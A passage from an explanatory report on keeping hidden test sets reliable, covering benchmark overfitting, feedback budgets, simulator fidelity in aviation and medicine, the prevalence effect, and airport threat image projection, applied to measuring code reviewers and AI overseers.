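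Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness and reduced the error bound from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. These guarantees are of little use for a bank of 100 cases, where 1/n^(1/3) is about 0.22. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. Several teams with separate accounts can also defeat the Ladder by pooling their results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If the company has three teams of trainers, they should share one Ladder.

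Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, reduce the report to pass or fail. Trainers who stop at the first pass see only fails before it, so in principle they could have written the same sequence of versions in advance by assuming that each one would fail. Reacting to results therefore doesn't make the test less reliable, and the tester can reject exponentially many bad versions in the number of test items, rather than the quadratically many that Thresholdout allows.

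The pass mark still has to allow for luck. If 100 independent versions are each truly 70% accurate, the chance that at least one passes a 100-case test is about 81% with a pass mark of 80% and 4% with a pass mark of 85%. But with the higher pass mark, a version that is truly 85% accurate will fail almost half the time.

### Why competitions have shown so little overfitting

The theory describes the worst case, but results from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, can show what usually happens. Competitors see their scores on part of the test on a public leaderboard, while Kaggle keeps their scores on the rest private until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the gap between them was typically under one percentage point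 for the best entries. Most of the outliers had very small test sets, some with about 100 examples, or had not split the data at random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, likewise finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although a few competitions have large gaps.

Also in 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the tests for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images, not to a decade of overfitting. The models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If developers had merely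 fitted the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new ones.

This evidence is reassuring for large tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and at that size even the best of 100 equally good versions gains only about one point from luck. A company's test with a few hundred cases is much closer to the outliers.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are also good because developers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, and so behave as if a Ladder were in place. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a test reports several scores. A version that isn't the best overall may be the best on one task, so many more submissions count as improvements. In the worst case, the number of test cases needed for k submissions rises from the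 order of log k to √k once there are about log k separate criteria.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real AI benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models. When the attacker saw a score for each task, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the total score. These were deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, a company that reports a separate sealed-bank hit rate for each kind of fault gives trainers more to fit than one overall score would. It can get that breakdown from practice cases instead.

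### A feedback budget

The company can turn this theory into a limit on how much trainers learn from the sealed bank. Suppose they receive b results before settling on a final version, and each result is one of r possible reports. Different reports could lead them to different versions, so they could end up with any of r^b versions. For a version fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n cases is too high by τ or more is at most e^(−2τ²n), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the final version's score is too high by that much is therefore at most

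r^b × e^(−2τ²n)

The proof for the Ladder counts possible paths in much the same way. If the company accepts a 5% risk that the final score is 10 points too high, it can release this many results first:

| Hidden cases | Pass or fail | Three grades | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 15 | 2 |

If trainers stop at the first pass, there is only one sequence of results to count, and the limit for 400 cases rises from 7 results to 149 versions. These figures are cautious because they assume the worst about how trainers use each result. The Kaggle competitions suggest that most people do far less damage. The differences between the columns matter more than the exact numbers, because they show that coarse results let the company use the same bank much longer.

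Reporting which cases an overseer got right would use up the budget at once. For 100 cases there are 2^100 possible lists, and trainers who also know the overseer's verdicts can work out the whole answer key. This is another reason to debrief only on practice cases. The company should also count every run on the sealed bank, including runs of versions it abandoned, and keep one budget for all its teams. When the budget runs out, the company needs new cases.

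The calculation assumes that the hidden cases are independent draws from a fixed population. Cases from the same family are not independent. If the correlation within families is 0.2, 400 cases from 25 families give only about as much information as 100 independent cases, which is too few to report any results under the table's limits. The population also changes whenever the AI system changes.

The theory also assumes that the people who design the next version see only the reported results. A human reviewer who takes the test reads every case and may remember it, however little the company reports, so only rotation limits this exposure. An AI overseer need not remember anything between runs, but its logs and written explanations may quote the hidden code, which exposes the test to trainers who read them to find out why a version failed.

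## Which kinds of realism training and measurement need from a simulator

A secret test can still be a poor imitation of the job. Reviewer A takes the 50-case test in a quiet room, knows that about half the cases are faulty, and has nothing else to do. At work, A reviews code between meetings, and perhaps one piece in a hundred contains a fault. The company could make the test more realistic in many ways, but doing so costs money, and training and measurement need different kinds of realism.

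Fidelity is how closely a simulated task resembles the real one. A simulator can be faithful in one respect and crude in another, so a single rating from low to high is not much use. For code review, fidelity has at least six parts:

- **Appearance:** whether the screen, room and tools look like those at work.
- **Deciding cues:** whether a case includes the information that would reveal the fault at work, such as the specification or the error log.
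- **Timing and surprise:** whether reviewers know when a fault is coming and what kind it will be.
- **Prevalence:** the share of cases that contain a fault.
- **Workload:** how many cases reviewers judge, how quickly, and what else they have to do.
- **Consequences:** what a missed fault or a false alarm costs the reviewer and everyone else.

### Simple simulators teach almost as well as elaborate ones

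Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate medical simulators, which can cost nearly six figures, with much simpler ones. The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitating a patient. Learners who trained on either kind of simulator did better than people who had no such training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate kind, and the average differences were 1% to 2%.

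This is less surprising if learning depends mainly on the cues that decide the answer. A heart murmur sounds much the same from a loudspeaker on a desk as from inside a lifelike mannequin. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training*, a later paper on health education, recommends dropping the word "fidelity" and distinguishing physical resemblance from functional task alignment, which is whether the simulator makes learners do what the real task requires. It advises teachers to concentrate on functional task alignment. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions*, which looks beyond medicine, also finds that greater fidelity does not always make skills carry over better to the job.

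The company can therefore probably train reviewers with plain text files instead of a copy of its review platform. But it can't leave out the specification for the insurance function, because nothing else shows that the premium depends on the actual number of days in the year. Simple cases also let reviewers practice more. If they need five minutes for a short extract and 20 minutes for a full code change, they can judge 12 extracts an hour but only three full changes. They still need to practice on some full changes, because finding the suspicious part of a long file is part of the skill.

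These studies compare how much people learn, so they do not show that a simple simulator is good enough for measurement. Two simulators can teach equally well even if scores on one of them predict performance at work poorly.

Appearance may matter little there too. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and others at their own clinics. Overall, their diagnostic performance did not differ significantly between the two settings. But the radiologists knew in both settings that they were reading a test set, so the comparison can't show whether they read real patients' mammograms equally well.

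### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators that reproduce the cockpit in detail, but they often know which emergency is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether knowing this matters. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic 747 simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. They faced each one both as they had practised it and in an unexpected form.

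All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions, but they often struggled or made critical errors with the unexpected ones, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, a thesis on surprise in flying, adds that their responses to the unexpected versions varied much more and that some pilots did not recognise what was happening. Geven attributes these difficulties to routine drills, which never give pilots practice in recognising an emergency.

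The familiar version was nearly useless as a measurement because every pilot did well on it, including those who would fail to recognise a stall in different circumstances. The cockpit was highly realistic, but the test left out the hardest part of the task.

Kinney criticises the experiment because the researchers told the pilots that they were not assessing personal skill, which may have reduced their effort. Kinney also objects that the other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and acted only when asked, even when playing the captain, who would normally take charge. If these conditions were the same for both versions, they explain only part of the difference, although a passive colleague probably does more harm when the crew has to work out what is wrong.

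The experiment also changed two things at once, since the unexpected emergencies both came as a surprise and looked different from those in training. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated the two by giving 20 pilots exactly the same stall twice. Before one stall, the pilots knew that they would have to recover as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement. Half the pilots had the surprise first. The researchers then checked four parts of the recommended recovery:

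| What the pilot should do | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| React promptly to stall warnings and avoid causing new ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

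None of the pilots did better when surprised, and 14 did worse. Their average response time doubled from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because the researchers had distracted the surprised pilots by asking them to look away and rate how sick they felt just as the stall began. Kinney objects that this distraction may also explain the other errors. The pilots considered such distraction typical of real flights, so the result is still relevant to performance at work, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of surprise. All 20 recovered the aircraft without a dramatic loss of height. The announced test would therefore have exaggerated how well they followed the procedure but correctly indicated that they could recover from a stall.

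Kinney also describes an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues (2014), who trained pilots in stall recovery until all were proficient. When a stall then came earlier than the pilots expected, only 22% of them used the correct procedure. The experiment did not include an expected stall after the training for comparison, so something other than surprise may have caused part of the failure.

A test for code reviewers does not need to frighten them. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), distinguishes startle, a brief reflex set off by something sudden and intense, from surprise, which comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. In Kinney's simulator experiments, pilots flew worse in unexpected emergencies, but poor performance was not associated with greater physical arousal. The company can surprise reviewers by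 not telling them what kind of fault to expect, and can go further by running unannounced exercises during normal work.

### How varied practice prepares people for surprises

Because almost anything can surprise a pilot, NLR concludes that training for surprise has to be useful beyond the event the pilot practises. Gawron and Jones (2002) tested 40 pilots on several ways an aircraft can go out of control. All of them recovered from wind shear, but few understood how to use a banked turn to recover when the nose was too high, and the pilots' recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

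Landman's team tested one way of doing this in a second experiment, published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots learned to fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten had unpredictable and varied practice, and the other ten formed a control group. The researchers assigned most pilots at random but moved three to balance experience between the groups.

Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying in total. An engine failed during six take-offs and four low passes over a runway, and the rudder failed during another four low passes. The control group flew all the runs of one kind before starting the next, knew in advance what would fail, and mostly repeated identical conditions. For the other group, the researchers mixed the kinds of run, changed the wind and the timing of the failure, and warned the pilots only that something would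 go wrong. After the first of each pair of runs, the researchers explained the failure and how to respond.

In the main test, at a different airport, one engine gradually lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised managing uneven engine power, but they had to work out for themselves how to land in this condition.

| Test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
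|---|---|---|
| Related surprise: landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Related surprise: average throttle at the critical landing speed (lower is safer) | 19% | 56% |
| Unrelated surprise: average time to identify a faulty speed indicator | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Manual flying, before and after practice | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Of the eight pilots in the control group who failed, four lost control in flight and four landed somewhere else. If the type of practice made no difference, a split as lopsided as nine against two would happen about once in 180 such experiments.

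The groups had similar manual skills in one control test, so the varied group was not simply better at steering. In the other, the varied group did not do significantly better with the faulty speed indicator, which was unrelated to the practice. Its advantage therefore probably came from understanding uneven power better, not from a general ability to cope with surprises. The study was too small to rule out some general benefit, though. The published averages imply a 95% interval from about 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster for the varied group.

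The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice, so a company that judged courses by performance during practice would have picked the wrong one. The result also supports the medical studies on appearance, since the cockpit looked like a jet airliner's but the simulated aircraft behaved like a small propeller plane. However, the pilots took the test in the same simulator soon after a short practice session, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a real aircraft.

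A course for reviewers could follow the same pattern. The trainer would mix race conditions with boundary errors and missing input checks, vary the program and the programming style, and explain each fault only after the reviewer had looked for it. This should help reviewers recognise new race conditions, but it probably won't teach them insurance conventions.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

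Half the cases in the company's test are faulty because a test with few faults says little about a reviewer's hit rate. At work faults may be much rarer, and this has two separate effects. The first is arithmetic. If p is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Reviewer A's hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 20%. With those rates, 10,000 pieces of code would produce these results:

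| Prevalence | Faulty pieces | Faults flagged | Sound pieces flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

A is equally skilled in all three rows, but at 1% prevalence A's colleagues would have to investigate about 25 flags to find one fault, and may soon stop taking A's flags seriously. The same arithmetic applies to an AI overseer.

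The second effect is on people's behaviour. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show it too.

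When targets are rare, people raise their threshold for reporting one, so they give fewer false alarms but miss more targets. They also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and decided more quickly that nothing was there. If A's d′ stays at 1.68 but a higher threshold lowers the hit rate to 60%, the false-alarm rate falls to 7.6%. In 10,000 pieces of code at 1% prevalence, A would wrongly flag about 750 sound pieces instead of 1,980, but would miss 40 faults instead of 20.

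A higher threshold makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should flag a piece of code when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from faulty code as from sound code, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At 1% prevalence, β is 99 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Reviewer A would then flag only about 3 of the 100 faulty pieces and almost none of the sound ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, and A's original threshold, halfway between the averages for sound and faulty code, is right. Reviewers therefore need to know how much each kind of error matters.

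The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) inserted extra known cases into a simulated screening task. This changed people's threshold, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that it helped them tell tumours from normal tissue.

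Frequent faults are useful in training because a reviewer who sees one fault in every hundred cases gets very little practice at recognising them. The company should then add some practice with rare faults, so that reviewers don't return to work with too low a threshold for flagging a case. An AI overseer that judges each case in a new session doesn't see a long run of sound cases, so the rarity of faults affects its threshold only if its instructions mention it.

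### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that breast screening finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America, while laboratory search tasks usually contain a target half the time. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared radiologists' performance on the same mammograms in the two settings.

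They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious patient details, and slipped them into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. One of 14 radiologists read each case. The system revealed that a case was part of the study only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in the laboratory in about three hours.

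| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | Normal cases wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

A company that relied on the laboratory result would badly underestimate how many cancers its staff miss. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the clinical result comes from one reading of each cancer and has a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The d′ values, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic than in the laboratory. But the clinical d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.9, so this difference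 may be due to chance. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which prevalence did not change radiologists' ability to tell the two apart, only how confident they were in calling a case abnormal.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their verdicts would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. But people who know someone will score them may search more carefully. The researchers could not run a fully matched comparison, because they could not raise prevalence in a screening clinic to 50%, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

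Not every medical study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The company therefore has to measure how prevalence affects its own reviewers rather than subtract 18 points from their hit rate.

A separate test with 1% prevalence would need 2,500 cases to include 25 faulty ones. At five minutes per case, each reviewer would spend 208 hours on it, compared with about four hours on the 50-case test. The practical alternative is to add a few cases with known faults to ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did and as airports do when they insert images of threats into scans of bags. The company must keep the number small because each added fault raises the prevalence it is trying to preserve.

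### Workload and consequences

Reviewers may miss more faults at the end of a long day than in a short test. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 2.9 million mammogram readings in Norway by their position in the batch, allowing for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The company could analyse its own test in the same way. It should give each reviewer the cases in a different random order, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the last ten cases were harder or the reviewers were tired.

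People may also react faster when they know they are in a simulator. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods, a researcher on complex systems, said that a response that takes pilots five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft. Reviewers who expect a fault in the next few minutes have a similar advantage.

Mistakes in training should have few consequences, so that reviewers can try out a judgement and learn from the result. In a measurement, the lack of consequences can change how readily reviewers flag a case. If false alarms have no consequences in the test but delay a release at work, reviewers will flag more cases in the test. Rewards can correct this only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that uneven rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.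 A bonus for each fault found would therefore not make a test realistic if half its cases contained faults.

The company can spend its money on different parts of fidelity for the two purposes:

| Part of fidelity | What training needs | What measurement needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Tools simple enough that reviewers can concentrate on the code | The usual tools, or enough time to get used to the test's tools | Randomly assign equally difficult cases to the test viewer and the usual tool, then compare d′ |
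| Deciding cues | Everything that reveals the fault at work, with hints for beginners that the trainer later removes | The same information as at work, with no giveaway from the way someone planted the fault | Correct the fault and leave the rest of the case alone; if reviewers still flag it more than other sound cases, it contains a giveaway |
| Timing and surprise | Mixed and varied faults without warning, followed by an explanation | No warning about which case is faulty or what kind of fault it contains | Warn a random half of the reviewers about the kind of fault and compare hit rates |
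| Prevalence | Frequent faults at first, then some practice with rare ones | The prevalence at work, or a separate estimate of how rarity changes the hit rate | Place equally difficult known cases in the test and in ordinary work, and compare both hit rates and false-alarm rates |
| Workload | Short sessions at first, then normal deadlines and interruptions | The usual number of cases, deadlines and interruptions | Compare time per case with work records, and errors early and late in a session |
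| Consequences | Mistakes that do no harm and lead to feedback | The same relative cost of misses and false alarms as at work | Compare reviewers' thresholds in the test with their thresholds on known cases at work |

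## Airport screening: one system that trains and measures at once

Airports have been adding cases with known answers to ordinary work for more than twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners, the security officers who inspect these images, find out at once whether they caught the inserted threat. The inserted threats keep screeners alert and give them practice, and the airport also grades them on the results.

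### How the system works

For cabin baggage, the sequence is:

1. The system picks a picture from its library at random and places it at a random position in the image of a bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. If the system had inserted a picture, it tells the screener, records a hit and removes the picture so that the screener can inspect the bag again. Otherwise it reports that it had inserted nothing, and staff examine the bag.
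4. If the screener doesn't press the button in time, a message reveals the missed picture and the system records a miss.

Real bombs and guns are so rare at checkpoints that screeners would get almost no feedback without the fake threats projected into X-ray images, and people miss rare targets more often. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate on these fake threats falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

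The feedback can mislead people too. When the system reports that it did not insert a suspicious object, the object is really in the bag. But screeners who only see projected threats may take that report to mean that the bag is safe.

### A million projected images at one airport

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 projected images from one European airport. The airport's 728 screeners inspected them between July 2015 and June 2019, and 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. The airport had two kinds of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 pictures, and replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year.

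Each threat object appears in four pictures taken from different angles, so a library holds only about 250 objects. Screeners inspected an average of 345 projected images per half-year. At that rate, if the airport replaced no pictures, a screener who stayed all four years would see each picture about 1.4 times and each object about 5.5 times. Replacing 10% of the pictures at random each year would leave 66% of the originals in use after four years.

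To estimate reliability, the researchers split each screener's projected images into two random halves and calculated how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

The formula assumes that all the cases measure the same skill and that their errors are independent. These assumptions were doubtful for TIP, because every picture appears in a different bag, but its predictions matched the observed reliabilities well.

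In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. With 357 images, k is 3.84 and the formula gives 3.84 × 0.7 / (1 + 2.84 × 0.7) = 0.90. By the eighth half-year, screeners needed about twice as many images for the same reliability:

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners with too few | Images needed, eighth half-year | Screeners with too few |
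|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to meet that standard, partly because more of them were spending time in other areas or on equipment outside the study.

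A software company would struggle to collect this much data. At a rate of 2.9%, 345 projected images in six months means about 11,900 bags. A code reviewer who judges 20 pieces of code a day for 110 working days sees only 2,200 pieces, and about 64 of them would contain a seeded fault at the same rate. If each seeded fault were as informative as a projected image in the airport's first half-year, the reliability would be about 0.62. The company could use such results to track its reviewers as a group, but not to decide who needs retraining.

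### Why higher scores became less reliable

The average hit rate rose over the four years and reached about 90% in the later periods. The differences between screeners shrank at the same time, probably because of a ceiling effect, in which most people score too close to the maximum for a test to show much difference between them.

Some assumed figures show how this works. Suppose each screener inspects 100 projected images and the average hit rate is 85%. Luck then gives each score a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. If the screeners' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, reliability, which is the share of the variance that comes from true differences, is

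5.7² / (5.7² + 3.6²) = 0.71

Now suppose the average rises to 92% and the standard deviation of the true hit rates falls to 3 points. The standard error falls to 2.7 points, so each score is more precise. But reliability falls to 3² / (3² + 2.7²) = 0.55, because the differences between screeners have shrunk even more. These reliabilities are close to what the Spearman–Brown formula gives for 100 images in the airport's first and eighth half-years. The airport could still measure its average hit rate well, but it had more trouble identifying its weakest screeners.

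Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found even lower reliability. They compared the hit rates of 333 cabin-baggage screeners on odd and even days. Even with seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33. Because each hit rate used only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula raises the reliability estimate for the full seven months to 0.50, which is still too low for judging individuals.

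The second study, which followed 74 screeners of suitcases that travel in the aircraft's hold, gave much better results. These screeners do not see the passengers or their bags, so the system can show them complete images of bags that aren't there. The correlation between screeners' scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

The cabin screeners had practised with the same library for several weeks before the measurement began, while the hold screeners had practised with different pictures. This may be partly why the cabin screeners' scores hit a ceiling, but the hold library was also harder, and it always showed a bomb in the same place in the same bag. So the two studies can't show how much the separate practice pictures helped.

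To avoid a ceiling, Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more pictures, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This should make the differences between screeners visible again. Replacing the easiest pictures also lowers everyone's hit rate without any change in skill, so a fixed pass mark becomes harder to reach and comparisons with earlier years need an adjustment.

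### Do high scorers catch real weapons?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. It ran 1,184 of these tests, involving 474 screeners, according to the paper's abstract, although other parts of the paper give slightly different numbers. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, a lower rate than for projected images.

Screeners with higher TIP scores did better on covert tests. According to the results table, each increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of passing by 1.463 (95% interval about 1.25 to 1.72). The text gives 1.481, but the table's figure matches the model's coefficient. With an average pass rate of 79%, this multiplier implies a pass rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the average hit rate and about 72% for a screener one standard deviation below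 it.

The model controlled for the kind of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of each test. Difficulty mattered far more than the TIP score. The odds of passing were 88% lower in tests rated most difficult than in those rated least difficult. However, the airport's quality-control team reviewed these ratings after each test, when it could have known the result, and people may judge a missed item to have been harder than it was.

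Two of the four authors also belong to CASRA, a research centre in Zurich that developed software for analysing TIP data (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2018). They may therefore have an interest in showing that the data are useful, though they openly report the falling reliability.

An earlier comparison was less encouraging. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) mainly evaluated a mobile app test, but it also compared TIP scores with covert tests. It found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues considered the validity of TIP scores unclear.

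Correlations are likely to be weak when each screener takes only a few covert tests. Screeners at the European airport took an average of 2.5. If their true pass rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, even a perfect measure of their skill would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with their test results. The absence of a correlation is therefore weak evidence against TIP.

The link with covert tests suggests that TIP can help to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but it doesn't show that the rise in hit rates reflected real improvement. As in Kentucky's schools, a correlation can survive even if everyone's score is inflated by the same amount. It would be better to check whether covert-test results improved as TIP scores rose, but the model can't show this because it has no term for the date.

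The difference in level between the two measures doesn't settle the matter either, because covert tests may always have been harder.

### What makes projected threats easy to find

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images, drawn at random from the X-ray machines there. Thirty-four percent of the images looked unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle among neatly arranged objects. Others showed a threat that nobody would try to smuggle that way, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

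A screener could learn to spot the odd angle instead of the bomb. To measure this effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the threat. Odd angles did make threats easier to find. They estimate that if the angles looked natural, the miss rate for the affected threats would be 6.5 percentage points higher. Since about one image in six was affected, the overall miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not clearly easier to find.

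The choice of bag made a much bigger difference. When the researchers left out images with little clutter, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary TIP score overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. A company that plants bugs mainly in ten-line functions would have the same problem, even if every bug looked natural.

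Both flaws raise the hit rate, but they explain an increase over time only if the pictures changed or screeners gradually learnt to exploit the flaws.

### Better detection or familiar pictures?

Screeners in the four-year airport study may have become better at finding threats through experience, training or the selection of new staff. They may also have learned to recognize the pictures. Buser and colleagues say they could not separate these explanations with their data. In an earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), Buser suggested replacing, for example, 10% of the pictures every year to keep screeners from overlearning them. The airport was already replacing at least that many, and the hit rate still rose.

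The rise could also have happened because screeners became readier to press the button. The TIP system did not provide usable false-alarm rates, and screeners can differ greatly in how often they raise an alarm. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, individual cabin screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags without a projected threat. Some of those alarms were correct, because passengers do carry prohibited items.

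Suppose a screener has a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the usual model behind d′, a lower threshold that doubles false alarms to 10% would raise the hit rate to 92% without any gain in skill. But Buser found that this model fits X-ray screening poorly, because impressions of bags with threats vary more than impressions of harmless bags. The recommended alternative is

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

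where s is the spread of impressions from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. With the recommended value of about 0.6, false alarms would have to rise to about 15% to produce the same hit rate of 92%. A company should check whether its own reviewers' results fit the equal-spread model before relying on d′.

To separate skill from familiarity, the airport would need to know when each picture entered the library and which screeners had already seen it. Three comparisons would then help:

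| Comparison | Result if detection improved | Result if screeners learnt the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rates on newly added pictures, the first time each screener sees them, by year | They rise | They stay the same |
| Hit rates on the same picture, for screeners who have seen it often and those who never have | They are similar | Those who have seen it do better |
| Pass rates in equally difficult covert tests, by year | They rise | They stay the same |

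The second comparison is close to a randomized experiment, because the system picks images at random and so chance decides which screeners have already seen a particular one. The airport could compare screeners who have seen the same total number of projected images and are looking at that image in the same month. If those who had seen it before did better, the cause would be their earlier exposure. The airport could also test whether the learning carries over to a new angle, by comparing screeners who had seen the same bomb from another angle with screeners who had never seen it.

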